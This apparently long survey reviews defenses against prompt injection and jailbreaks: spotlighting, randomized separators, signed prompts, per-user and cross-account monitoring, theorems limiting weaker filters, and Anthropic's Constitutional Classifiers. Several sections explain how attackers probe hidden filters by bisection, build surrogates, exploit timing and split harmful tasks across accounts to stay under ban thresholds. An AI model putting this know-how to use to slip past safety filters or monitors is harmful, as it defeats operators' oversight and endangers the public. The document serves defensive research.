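*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three versions of spotlighting. Delimiting puts marks around the untrusted text, datamarking inserts a marker throughout it, and encoding converts it to a form such as Base64. The paper warns that an attacker who learns the delimiters can easily imitate them, and it recommends datamarking with randomized markers. Researchers still often test delimiting, the weakest version. *RAISED* (2026) explains that the implementation in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for AI agents,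 wraps every tool result in the same pair of angled quotation marks.

The adaptive search that defeated spotlighting in Nasr and colleagues' tests ran on AgentDojo, so it may well have faced the fixed marks. Random marks would probably not have changed much, because the two successful attacks on spotlighting that they print don't contain the marks. Both attacks read like routine administrative requests, and the model followed them even though they were inside the marked area. But on GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, so marking can have some effect on some models.

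That effect may have little to do with secrecy. Shi and colleagues inserted markers into e-mails every eight characters and found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, which made the model less likely to recognize it as an instruction. The model also has to read the marked text to do its job. Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to analyze defenses for agents. If the original text can be recovered from the marked version, a worst-case model can undo the marking, so spotlighting's security depends on an assumption about how the model behaves.

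Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, randomize the marks. For each request, their system picks one of 84 pairs of separators and a version of the surrounding instructions. They derive the formula given earlier, with 1/n in place of 2⁻ᵏ for a pool of n separators. They selected separators that attacks overcame after a wrong guess at most about 5% of the time on average, for which the formula gives a breach rate of about 6%. In tests with 1,200 fixed attacks, success rates ranged from 1.8% on GPT-3.5 to 8.2% on Llama 3.

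A key chosen from a public list of 84 is weak. An attacker who guesses once per attempt has a better than even chance of a match within 58 attempts. The 5% figure is less reliable than the 1/84 because Wang and colleagues estimated it from variants of 20 strong attacks, and an attacker could write a better one.

In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) fixed the guessing problem by generating a new 96-bit separator for every request. In one of their test attacks, the model always repeated its separators when asked, but changing them limits the damage because a leaked separator is useless for the next request.

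Another attack, written in altered spelling with an urgent tone, succeeded against Llama-3.3-70B 88% of the time with separators from the pool and 38% with fresh ones. The model leaked no separator in any of those runs, so all 38 successes in 100 attempts with fresh separators came without the key. The attack was a fixed text that didn't try to guess separators, so the improvement can't be due to the longer key making them harder to guess. It may instead have come from the new separators looking more like boundaries to the model. On a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 45% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

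The next table applies the three conditions to each scheme.

| Scheme | Hard to guess? | New for each request? | Does every attack need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel's string | Yes | Possible, but one string by default | No |
| MELON's dummy task | No, the paper prints it | Possible | Probably not |
| Fixed delimiters | No | No | No |
| 84 separators | No | Yes, from a public list | No |
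| 96-bit separators | Yes | Yes | No |

### Signed instructions

Several recent schemes use cryptography to show which parts of a prompt come from a trusted source. *FATH* (2024), an early example, uses authentication tags based on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a text. *A2AS* (2025) attaches hashes to prompts so that software can reject altered prompts. A hash proves who wrote a prompt only if computing it requires a secret key, because anyone can compute an ordinary hash.

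*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The application labels each part of a prompt as trusted or untrusted and signs the label together with the text. A gateway checks every signature before the prompt reaches the model. When Peh inserted a forged "trusted" section, the gateway rejected the prompt. The key meets all three conditions for this kind of attack, even if it stays the same across requests, because a forger can't reuse a signature with different text.

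But an attacker doesn't have to forge a label, because the model may follow instructions in a malicious e-mail even when a genuine label marks it as untrusted. In Peh's test of 300 injection attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 260 succeeded without the labels and none succeeded with them. The models were following an added instruction about how to treat labelled text, which is essentially spotlighting. They never checked the signatures, so the signatures can't explain the result. Peh used a fixed set of attempts and did not test an attacker who adapted to the labels. Peh acknowledges that the method authenticates text but doesn't determine how the model interprets it.

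The same limit applies to the theorem in *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025), which states that text from a low-trust source can't obtain a higher trust label undetected unless the attacker breaks a standard keyed hash. This is a strong guarantee about labels, but whether low-trust text can still sway the model depends on other parts of the system. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, combine authenticated prompts with a tamper-evident record of everything the model has read and rules about what agents may do. They report detecting 100% of a set of representative attacks with no false positives, but an informed attacker would look for an attack outside that set. Adaptive tests of signed prompts are still hard to find. Until more exist, the safest use for signatures is in ordinary software that blocks unsigned actions, since that check doesn't depend on how a model reads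 the text.

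## How much of a hidden filter can be learned by using it

Anyone with an account can send prompts and see which ones are blocked, even if the filter is well hidden. Carlini and colleagues say a defender may rely on a secret only if attackers can't extract it by sending queries. Whether a hidden filter meets that condition depends on how much each reply reveals and how many replies an attacker can collect.

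### What each reply reveals

A yes-or-no answer from a filter reveals at most one bit of information, but an attacker can find a simple secret with only a few answers. Suppose a filter blocks prompts that score above a hidden threshold between 0 and 1, and the attacker can calculate the score too. The attacker sends a prompt that scores 0.5. If it passes, the threshold is in the upper half of the range, so the next prompt should score 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to 1/2¹⁰, or about one part in 1,000. If a customer replaces NVIDIA's published perplexity threshold with a private one, an attacker may therefore need only about ten well-chosen prompts to estimate it closely. This assumes that the attacker can write prompts with roughly the right scores and can tell the filter's refusals from the model's own.

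Most filters are much more complicated. Meta's Prompt Guard has 86 million weights. Even if each had only two possible values, identifying them all would take at least 86 million yes-or-no answers. But an attacker doesn't need the weights, only a prompt that passes.

A confidence score makes such a prompt easier to find. Nasr and colleagues explain that their automated search would have been close to random if it had known only whether each attempt succeeded. They also gave it the agent's written output, and a separate model rated each attempt from 1 to 10. An attacker who can't see a detector's score can therefore still get some graded feedback if the agent's behavior is visible.

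If a block comes with a label such as "cyber" or "bio", the user can tell which classifier blocked the prompt. Even without a label, a user who sees a switch to a fallback model can tell that a classifier intervened rather than the main model refusing.

Response time can reveal which check blocked a request. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a check on the prompt alone can finish while the model is still processing the prompt, so it adds no visible delay. A check on the answer has to hold the answer back or cut it off partway. Some systems also send suspicious requests to a slower second check, so an attacker could infer from a long wait that a request looked suspicious even though it passed. An operator could hide the difference by delaying every reply, but that would slow the service for everyone.

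### Reverse engineering a spam filter

Researchers worked out much of the theory for spam filters, long before language models were common. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, consider an attacker who has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The attacker can submit any other message and see the verdict. Changing the attacker's ideal message x* into another message x has a cost,

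a(x) = Σ aᵢ × |xᵢ − xᵢ*|,

where xᵢ is the value of feature i, such as whether a certain word appears, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. For a spammer, the cost is how much less the altered message would sell.

Under one definition, an attacker reverse engineers a filter by finding the message that passes with the smallest penalty to the attacker, or one with at most k times that penalty. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the filter's description. The attacker doesn't have to learn how the filter treats every possible message.

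Lowd and Meek proved that this is possible for linear filters, which multiply each feature by a weight and block a message if the total is above a threshold. The earlier classifier, which flags prompts when 3x + y > 20, is linear, with x for wording and y for subject. A prompt with x = 6 and y = 6 scores 24. It would pass if x fell to about 4.67 or y fell to 2, and the attacker can find both points by repeatedly halving the search range. The required changes are 1.33 and 4, so wording counts three times as much as subject. Changing the wording is therefore the easier way past the filter, unless each point of that change is more than three times as hard to make as a point of change in subject. With continuous features like these, an attacker can get as close as they like to the passing message that is easiest for them to make.

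Filters that use yes-or-no features, such as the presence of a word, are harder to learn. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But if every change counts equally, an attacker who doesn't fully understand the filter can still efficiently find a message that gets past it with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

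The test used two kinds of linear filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated attacker didn't know the filters' nearly 290,000 features and mostly guessed from a list of English words.

| Words the attacker could try | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
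| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

More than half of the successful runs came within 17% of the minimum number of changes. The table leaves out runs that never found a usable starting point, which were 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyze, and expected an attacker who knew more about spam to need far fewer queries.

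In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended the theory to filters whose blocked or permitted region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Some other filters are hard to reverse engineer. If a filter passes only two messages, an attacker who has the one less useful to them can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. But such a filter would be useless on a general-purpose assistant, because it blocks almost everything.

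The theorems don't apply directly to the classifiers described earlier. Logistic regression is linear in the numbers of an embedding, but an attacker writes text and can't adjust those numbers one at a time. Random forests and fine-tuned models aren't linear. The theory also assumes a fixed filter with consistent verdicts, and Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of a filter stays useful after retraining.

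### Copying a filter

An attacker can also copy a system through model extraction, which means sending it many queries and training a substitute, called a surrogate, to imitate its replies. The attacker can then study the surrogate privately. An attack that works on the surrogate transfers if it also works on the original.

Sometimes the attacker can skip the training and download the filter. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, developed a test for whether a service uses a particular public guardrail. It sends harmless prompts that this guardrail wrongly flags and others pass, so the pattern of refusals identifies it. They tested for four guardrails, using 50 such prompts for each, on services that had one of ten guardrails or none. The test for input filters was right every time. This method can't identify a private filter unless the developer adapted it from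 a public one, but the results show that keeping a public filter's name secret gives little protection.

The evidence on copying private filters is weaker. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small public model to imitate ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, spending under $85 on queries. They report a match of over 0.92 with the originals' rules, but they measured this with multiple-choice questions about values, not decisions to block prompts. On jailbreak prompts, a separate safety model gave ChatGPT's replies an average toxicity score of 0.025 and the copy's 0.201, so the copy was much more permissive. They also asked the commercial systems to score the copy's answers, which gave them more information than a yes or no would. They didn't report using the copies to develop attacks on the originals.

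A very accurate copy can help an attacker greatly. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) built a surrogate for Llama 2 by taking the first half of its layers and training a small classifier on top to predict which prompts the full model would refuse. GCG attacks run directly on the full model succeeded 22% of the time, while those found on the surrogate succeeded against the full model 70% of the time. They think the surrogate was easier to attack because the search only had to change a classification, whereas the direct attack had to make the model begin its answer with particular words.

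This result doesn't show what an attacker could do with queries alone, because the researchers needed the model's weights to build the surrogate. They also copied the model's own tendency to refuse, not a separate input filter. Llama 2 was unusually resistant to the direct attack. With the same set of requests, that attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on each of the other four models, which left less room for improvement. Transfer between separately built filters can be much weaker. Hackett and colleagues gained at most 10 percentage points against Azure Prompt Shield by using scores from a public detector.

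### What people found with limited information

People can find attacks without building a copy of the defense or knowing which one they face. In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 people tried to win a share of $20,000 in prizes by writing text to hijack an AI agent. Participants beat all 40 challenges, even though the organizers hid the models' names and the defenses.

Human participants together succeeded in all 29 shared scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors people because one success by any participant counted, while the search had a single run per scenario. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would also have improved the search's result.

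Participants in the competition had limited information about the defenses but a lot of feedback. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and the website showed whether each attempt had succeeded. A company that shows users only a refusal reveals much less, so the competition doesn't show how well people would do with only yes-or-no answers.

### Watching many requests at once

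*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that an automated search using only yes-or-no feedback found universal jailbreaks against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI recommends monitoring traffic across many interactions, because a search produces suspicious patterns that a filter that checks one interaction at a time can't detect.

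Researchers first developed such defenses mainly for image classifiers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes its defenses as the first for language models to track each user's queries. But checking more than one message doesn't guarantee that a defense will catch an attack. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that adds up harm scores over a conversation. It caught 12% of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak and flagged 15% of the others. Each message in the jailbreaks looked polite and harmless, so it added little to the total.

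Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried combining evidence from different accounts. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives each request a suspiciousness score.
2. An embedding model places the request in a cluster with similar requests from other users.
3. If the request looks suspicious enough, or its cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, the system gathers the most suspicious examples.
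4. A language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

The new monitor was tested on cyberattacks that a program had split into innocent-looking tasks for separate accounts. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87%. Real attacks are probably much rarer than in either test, and the new monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. It added almost no delay to about 99% of requests, because few reached the fourth step.

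Six people then attacked successive versions for two months, with full access to the monitor, its scores and its clusters. They found that varying the vocabulary could spread an attack over several clusters and delay detection, so the researchers made the monitor compare each request with a set of related clusters. The exercise also showed that the monitor could catch ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers kept trying variants of the same prompt from different accounts. An attacker may know that this repetition gives them away and still be unable to avoid it while searching for a prompt that works.

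Sun and colleagues show a limit of this approach. Suppose three accounts each request a piece of work, and the pieces would be harmful only in combination. The accounts may belong to three strangers or to one person who will combine the answers elsewhere. If the service's records are identical in both cases, no monitor that relies on those records can distinguish them.

One study tested ten monitoring policies with 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests, meaning more than 1% of those that matched a piece of an attack or more than 0.5% of other traffic. In one comparison, an attacker with a fixed plan succeeded 47.2% of the time, while one who learned from which requests passed succeeded 99.4% of the time. An attack counted as successful if the service allowed every necessary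 piece, whether or not the answers were good enough to use.

Brown and colleagues probably got better results partly because their background traffic came from general coding and web tasks and wasn't chosen to match the pieces of an attack. Sun and colleagues' test is closer to a service used by many security professionals. But their attackers send pieces that look acceptable individually, whereas someone probing a filter sends many closely related prompts that get blocked, which are easier to notice.

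### What it costs to keep asking

An operator can also limit how many answers an attacker gets. If a service bans accounts after a fixed number of flags, the attacker's cost is

cost = (flagged queries / flags allowed per account) × price of an account.

Account bans can make a search more expensive. Suppose a search produces 100,000 flagged queries, the service bans an account after 20 flags, and a new account costs $5, which is an assumed price. The attacker needs 5,000 accounts, which cost $25,000. AISI spent about $330 on 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system, and its accounts were not subject to bans. If the filter had flagged half of those queries, the same ban rule and account price would have added $82,500.

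Strict bans also affect honest users. With a false positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless prompts a day would collect 20 flags in about 20 days. The service could instead ban accounts only for 20 flags in one day, which this user would almost never reach. But an attacker with 100 accounts could then stop at 19 flags a day on each and complete the search in 53 days, for $500. Attackers can also use multiple accounts to get around rate limits. At 1,000 queries a day per account, sending 100,000 queries takes 100 days with one account and one day with 100.

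Identity checks make it harder to get more accounts. If each verified identity cost an attacker $100, the search in the first example would cost $500,000. Sun and colleagues also found that a monitor can work against an attacker with a fixed plan if ordinary users return under recognizable accounts, because the attacker's new accounts then stand out. However, they note that strong identity requirements reduce privacy and access.

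The operator can also make each answer less informative. Using the same wording for every refusal hides which classifier acted and makes it harder to tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal, but it also prevents honest users from learning what to change. Yao and colleagues suggest withholding or obscuring replies only when queries look like probing, which would affect fewer people. Some safeguards go further and give no sign that they have acted.

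Delayed review lets an operator examine requests later and ban related accounts together, so the attacker can't easily tell which prompts led to the ban. Brown and colleagues describe how Anthropic uncovered a hacking campaign against 30 targets by connecting evidence from separate sessions. But an attack may succeed before anyone reviews it, so delayed review is more useful against an attacker who needs to try many prompts than against a single request whose answer would already be dangerous.

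### Attacks that need few queries or none

All these measures depend on the attacker using the operator's service. With open weights, an attacker can run both the model and its filter privately, with no account to ban and no limit on queries. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. The lack of bans may explain only part of the gap, since attackers can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards.

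A closed service has the same problem if it uses a public filter. Once an attacker has identified the filter with a test like the one by Yang and colleagues, they can do most of the search on a downloaded copy. The service then receives only the finished prompts. If these transfer well, few will be flagged, and the ban rule in the example will barely hinder the attacker.

Attackers can also share what they find. A universal jailbreak that cost $25,000 to develop would cost $25 each if 1,000 people shared the cost, and nothing for anyone who copied it from a public forum. Someone who uses it once leaves no history of failed attempts. A monitor that compares accounts might detect many people sending similar prompts, but only after the jailbreak has begun to spread.

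## Limits on any filter weaker than the model it protects

The filters described so far failed for particular reasons, such as measuring the wrong thing or relying on a secret that attackers didn't need to know. Some theorists argue that better filters would still fail in some cases, whatever they measured, because working out what a text means can be too hard for any program, or for one with much less computing power than the model. Hiding the filter's design wouldn't help in those cases.

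### When no program can decide what a text means

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about a text's form, such as a list of banned words, from rules about its meaning, such as a ban on instructions for committing crimes. A program can easily check text against a list of words. For rules about meaning, the paper relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

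Suppose a filter has to block every program that would delete a user's files. Someone could write a program that runs a calculation and deletes the files only if the calculation ends. To judge it correctly, the filter would have to determine whether the calculation ends, and no algorithm can do that for every calculation. Prompts and answers can contain programs, so a filter that judges them by what those programs do faces the same problem.

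In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that can produce every possible finite text. They show that a filter that makes no mistakes on the model's outputs exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If no algorithm can, any filter that blocks all the forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes can still make them rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues point out that, for any pattern of use, some finite list of texts covers 99.9% of the traffic, or any other share short of all of it. A filter that passed only the permitted texts on that list would never pass a forbidden text and would wrongly block at most 0.1% of traffic. No general method can compile such lists when the policy is undecidable, but their existence means that undecidability sets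 no minimum error rate. Real models also have a maximum output length, so a perfect filter is possible in principle. Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but note that detecting malware is still hard.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result that does cover texts of limited length. They assume that the model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user asks for, and that an encoded answer is as forbidden as the original if the user can decode it. A filter that checks only the answer can't rule out that a harmless-looking text is an encoded forbidden answer, so it must block everything or nothing. This assumes a lot, because the proof allows codes that a user could write down only by already knowing the forbidden answer. They also acknowledge that the strict result doesn't cover filters that check the prompt as well as the answer.

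### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Another of their arguments doesn't depend on undecidability. They describe a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each e is a permitted piece and S is the way the pieces fit together. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that can each be harmless in ordinary software. A user can request them in separate conversations, and a filter that judges one conversation at a time finds nothing to block. Sun and colleagues' result about unlinkable accounts, described earlier, extends this problem to monitors that compare many requests.

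In the extreme case, two different permitted replies are enough, because a capable model could use them to spell out a forbidden answer one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character answer would take 8,000 replies. But the attacker usually needs to know S. Someone who collects single letters learns nothing, because they must already know the text to arrange them. The danger depends on whether the hard part of a task is making the pieces or assembling them, and Glukhov and colleagues think this must be judged case by case.

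*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) measures how much forbidden information an attacker can infer from a set of permitted answers. It proposes a mechanism that guarantees a limit on this leakage by randomizing responses, which makes them less useful.

### The gap in computing power

Companies usually make a filter much smaller than the model it protects, because a large one would be slow and expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study what an attacker can do with this gap. Their setting has four parts:

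- a source of innocent prompts, which are varied enough to be hard to predict
- an attacker who can write prompts about as quickly as that source
- a language model that gives harmful answers to some prompts
- a filter that runs much faster than the model and can query it during training, but can't read its weights

The filter must also pass nearly all innocent prompts.

Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many processors, because each step needs the result of the one before. In the version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, solving the puzzle means calculating

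r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Without the primes, the solver has to square r, then square the result, and so on t times. The creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If t is a billion and n has 2,048 bits, the solver needs a billion squarings and the creator only a few thousand multiplications. Nobody has proved that solvers can't find a shortcut too, but Ball and colleagues consider the assumption well supported by decades of experience.

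According to the theorem, for any such source of innocent prompts, there are a model and an attacker such that the attacker's prompts make the model produce harmful answers, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish those prompts from innocent ones. In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as the random variation found among innocent prompts. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter doesn't.

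The argument applies to any filter that is fast enough, such as a perplexity filter or a trained classifier, and the attacker doesn't need to know which one is in use. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) and SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* support the argument with demonstrations from 2025 and 2026 in which commercial filters passed disguised requests that the protected models could read.

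### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that filtering fails for at least one model, which Ball and colleagues built for the proof. They concede that its behavior may be contrived. In the 2026 conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, they reply that an outside body may have to impose a filter without seeing a model's internals, so the filter should work for every model, and one counterexample is enough. This is a good answer for a regulator who wants one filter for all models, but a company that filters its own model needs to know about that model, and the theorem doesn't establish that the company's model would solve such a puzzle.

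Ball and colleagues also cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which someone stole over $60 million through a flaw that had once seemed contrived. The theft is a reason to take such flaws seriously, but we can't tell from one case how often they matter.

The theorem also requires a large gap between the filter and the model. If the puzzle takes t steps, the formal theorem covers only filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1. As a rough illustration, if ε were 0.5 and t were a trillion, it would cover filters that take fewer than about a million steps. A filter that does a tenth of the model's work is far outside that range. Quanta's summary, that any safety system with fewer computational resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities, therefore goes further than the proof.

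The relevant resource is also the number of consecutive steps a model takes, not its number of weights. The 2026 version notes that Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta, has about 12 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models. This is evidence of a gap in resources, but a small model that runs for longer can take more steps than a large one that answers immediately.

Even where an attack exists, it may be expensive to find or produce nothing useful. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports that current filters can often block most existing jailbreaks, especially those not designed to get past a filter. Amer and colleagues give a simple way to think about the remaining risk. If α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is an attacker's chance of getting a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the least harm such an output does, then

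expected harm per use ≥ α × σ × λ.

If one use in 10,000 is an attack and 1% of attacks succeed, there is one success per million uses. That rate could be tolerable for insults but not for help with a biological weapon. The theorems don't give a value for σ, so developers have to estimate it with adaptive tests.

### Why easy detection is suspect

A filter's job may not be much easier than the model's, even though the filter only has to notice that something is wrong with a prompt. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) makes a similar argument about image classifiers, which attackers can fool with small changes to a picture.

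Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that can refuse to label an image. It is robust for an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within that distance, either gives the right label or refuses. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never refuses and correctly labels every altered version within ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered image, and use its label if it gives one.
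2. If it refuses, search for any image within ε/2 that the detector accepts, and use the label for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender writes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one.

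The search would take far too long in practice, but the theorem is useful for checking claims about detectors. One paper reported a detector with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 2.9 on a standard measure of distance. That result implies a slow classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30% against changes of that size. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. Their developers had probably overestimated them, since most had not tested adaptive attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

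Tramèr doubts that even a very slow classifier would be that good, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, and because nobody knew at the time how to turn extra computation into robustness. The second reason is weaker now. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that extra computation after seeing an input can make a defense stronger, at least on a task they constructed for the proof. They also cite experiments in which extra computation made reasoning models more robust.

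Applying Tramèr's theorem to prompts requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two prompts is never more than the distance through a third. The number of changed tokens qualifies, so the theorem can apply to the bounded changes that certificates cover. Similarity of meaning has no agreed measure of this kind, and a fluent jailbreak may share hardly any words with the plain request. For those attacks, the theorem is only an analogy, but a helpful one, because a filter that reliably catches disguised requests probably has to identify the underlying request, which is most of the work of understanding it.

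### Ways around the limits

Developers can avoid these theorems by dropping one of their assumptions, but each way of doing so has a cost.

| Change | Assumption dropped | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the answer as well as the prompt | The filter decides before the model has done its work | Delay, and computing spent on answers that are then blocked |
| Read the model's internal state | The filter has no access to the model's internals | Requires access to the model, and probably new training for each model |
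| Match the model's computation | The filter is much faster than the model | Roughly twice the computing |
| Rewrite every prompt | The model receives the attacker's exact text | Some honest requests change meaning |
| Accept only pre-approved prompts | Innocent prompts are varied and unpredictable | A much less useful assistant |
| Block actions instead of text | The filter must predict what a text will lead to | No protection when the text itself is harmful |

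Ball and colleagues prove that a filter that reads the model's answer can also fail, even if it has more computing power than the model. But this result concerns harm that neither the model nor the filter can measure, such as the long-term effects of a complicated business plan. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that if the measure of harm were computable, it would itself be a filter. The result therefore doesn't apply to plainly harmful answers. An attacker might ask for an encoded answer. The filter could block answers it can't read, but this would also block some legitimate ones.

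A model must recover a hidden request before acting on it, so its internal state should contain some trace of the request, but a filter might not be able to find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to hide behavior inside a model using cryptography, so inspecting a model from an untrusted developer may not reveal it. This is less of a worry for a company that trained the model itself.

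A filter that does as much computation as the model is expensive to run on every prompt. Running a weaker filter first and sending only suspicious prompts to the stronger one would save money, but it wouldn't help against the attack in the theorem. If the weaker filter can't tell hidden attacks from innocent prompts, it will send on about the same share of each. If it sends on 1% of innocent prompts, about 99% of the hidden attacks will never reach the stronger filter.

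A filter as capable as the model must also be trustworthy. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would still use an untrusted model if they had an equally capable one they trusted, and conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. This is a reason to train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but a second model could still catch the first one's mistakes. Ball and colleagues also prove that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail. This proof relies on a weaker assumption than the existence of time-lock puzzles.

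Rewriting a prompt may destroy whatever an attacker has hidden in it. Ball and colleagues show that this defense fails if the hidden content can survive the rewriting, as some watermarks (hidden marks that identify a text's source) are designed to do. No known watermark survives every edit, so heavier rewriting should remove more attacks. But it would also distort more honest requests.

Blocking actions comes with the clearest guarantee. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions without mistakes if it sees every action and can stop each one in time. The monitor only has to check whether the next action is on the list, not predict what a program will do. This suits an agent that sends payments or deletes files, but it can't stop a person from misusing an answer they have read.

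## Properties that hold up after disclosure

An attacker who knows that a filter measures perplexity can switch to fluent prose without giving anything up. Knowing that a filter looks for instructions for making a chemical weapon helps less if the attacker wants those instructions. The attacker can ask the model to disguise them, but the model has to be able to write in that disguise, the attacker has to be able to decode it, and the answer often gets worse.

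Other safeguards keep some value after disclosure, either because they tolerate some errors or because ordinary software limits what a hijacked model can do. All of them have drawbacks, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Filters trained on written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts from a "constitution", a list of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules for chemistry, for example, permit explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbid explaining how to purify restricted ones. The developers turn the rules into filters in four steps:

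1. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Programs vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model that has descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several messages.
4. The developers add a large pool of harmless text and fine-tune two classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies.

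The output classifier estimates after every token whether the whole reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

These are still classifiers trained on examples, so they can fail in the ways described earlier. But the developers vary both harmful and harmless examples, which should make style a poor guide to the label. In the earlier example, the classifier would then rely less on the wording, x, and more on the subject, y. An attacker who knows this gains little, because changing the subject means asking for something else.

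Written rules are also easier to update than a collection of past attacks. To cover a new kind of harm, the developers can edit the rules and generate new training data, although they still have to retrain.

### What the testers knew and found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). It offered a prize of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. The organizers described the system's architecture to the testers, which put them at the second of the four levels of knowledge, the general method. For most of the program, the organizers also told testers which of their answers had counted as successes and let them try once more.

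None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level of detail. No report answered more than five in full detail.

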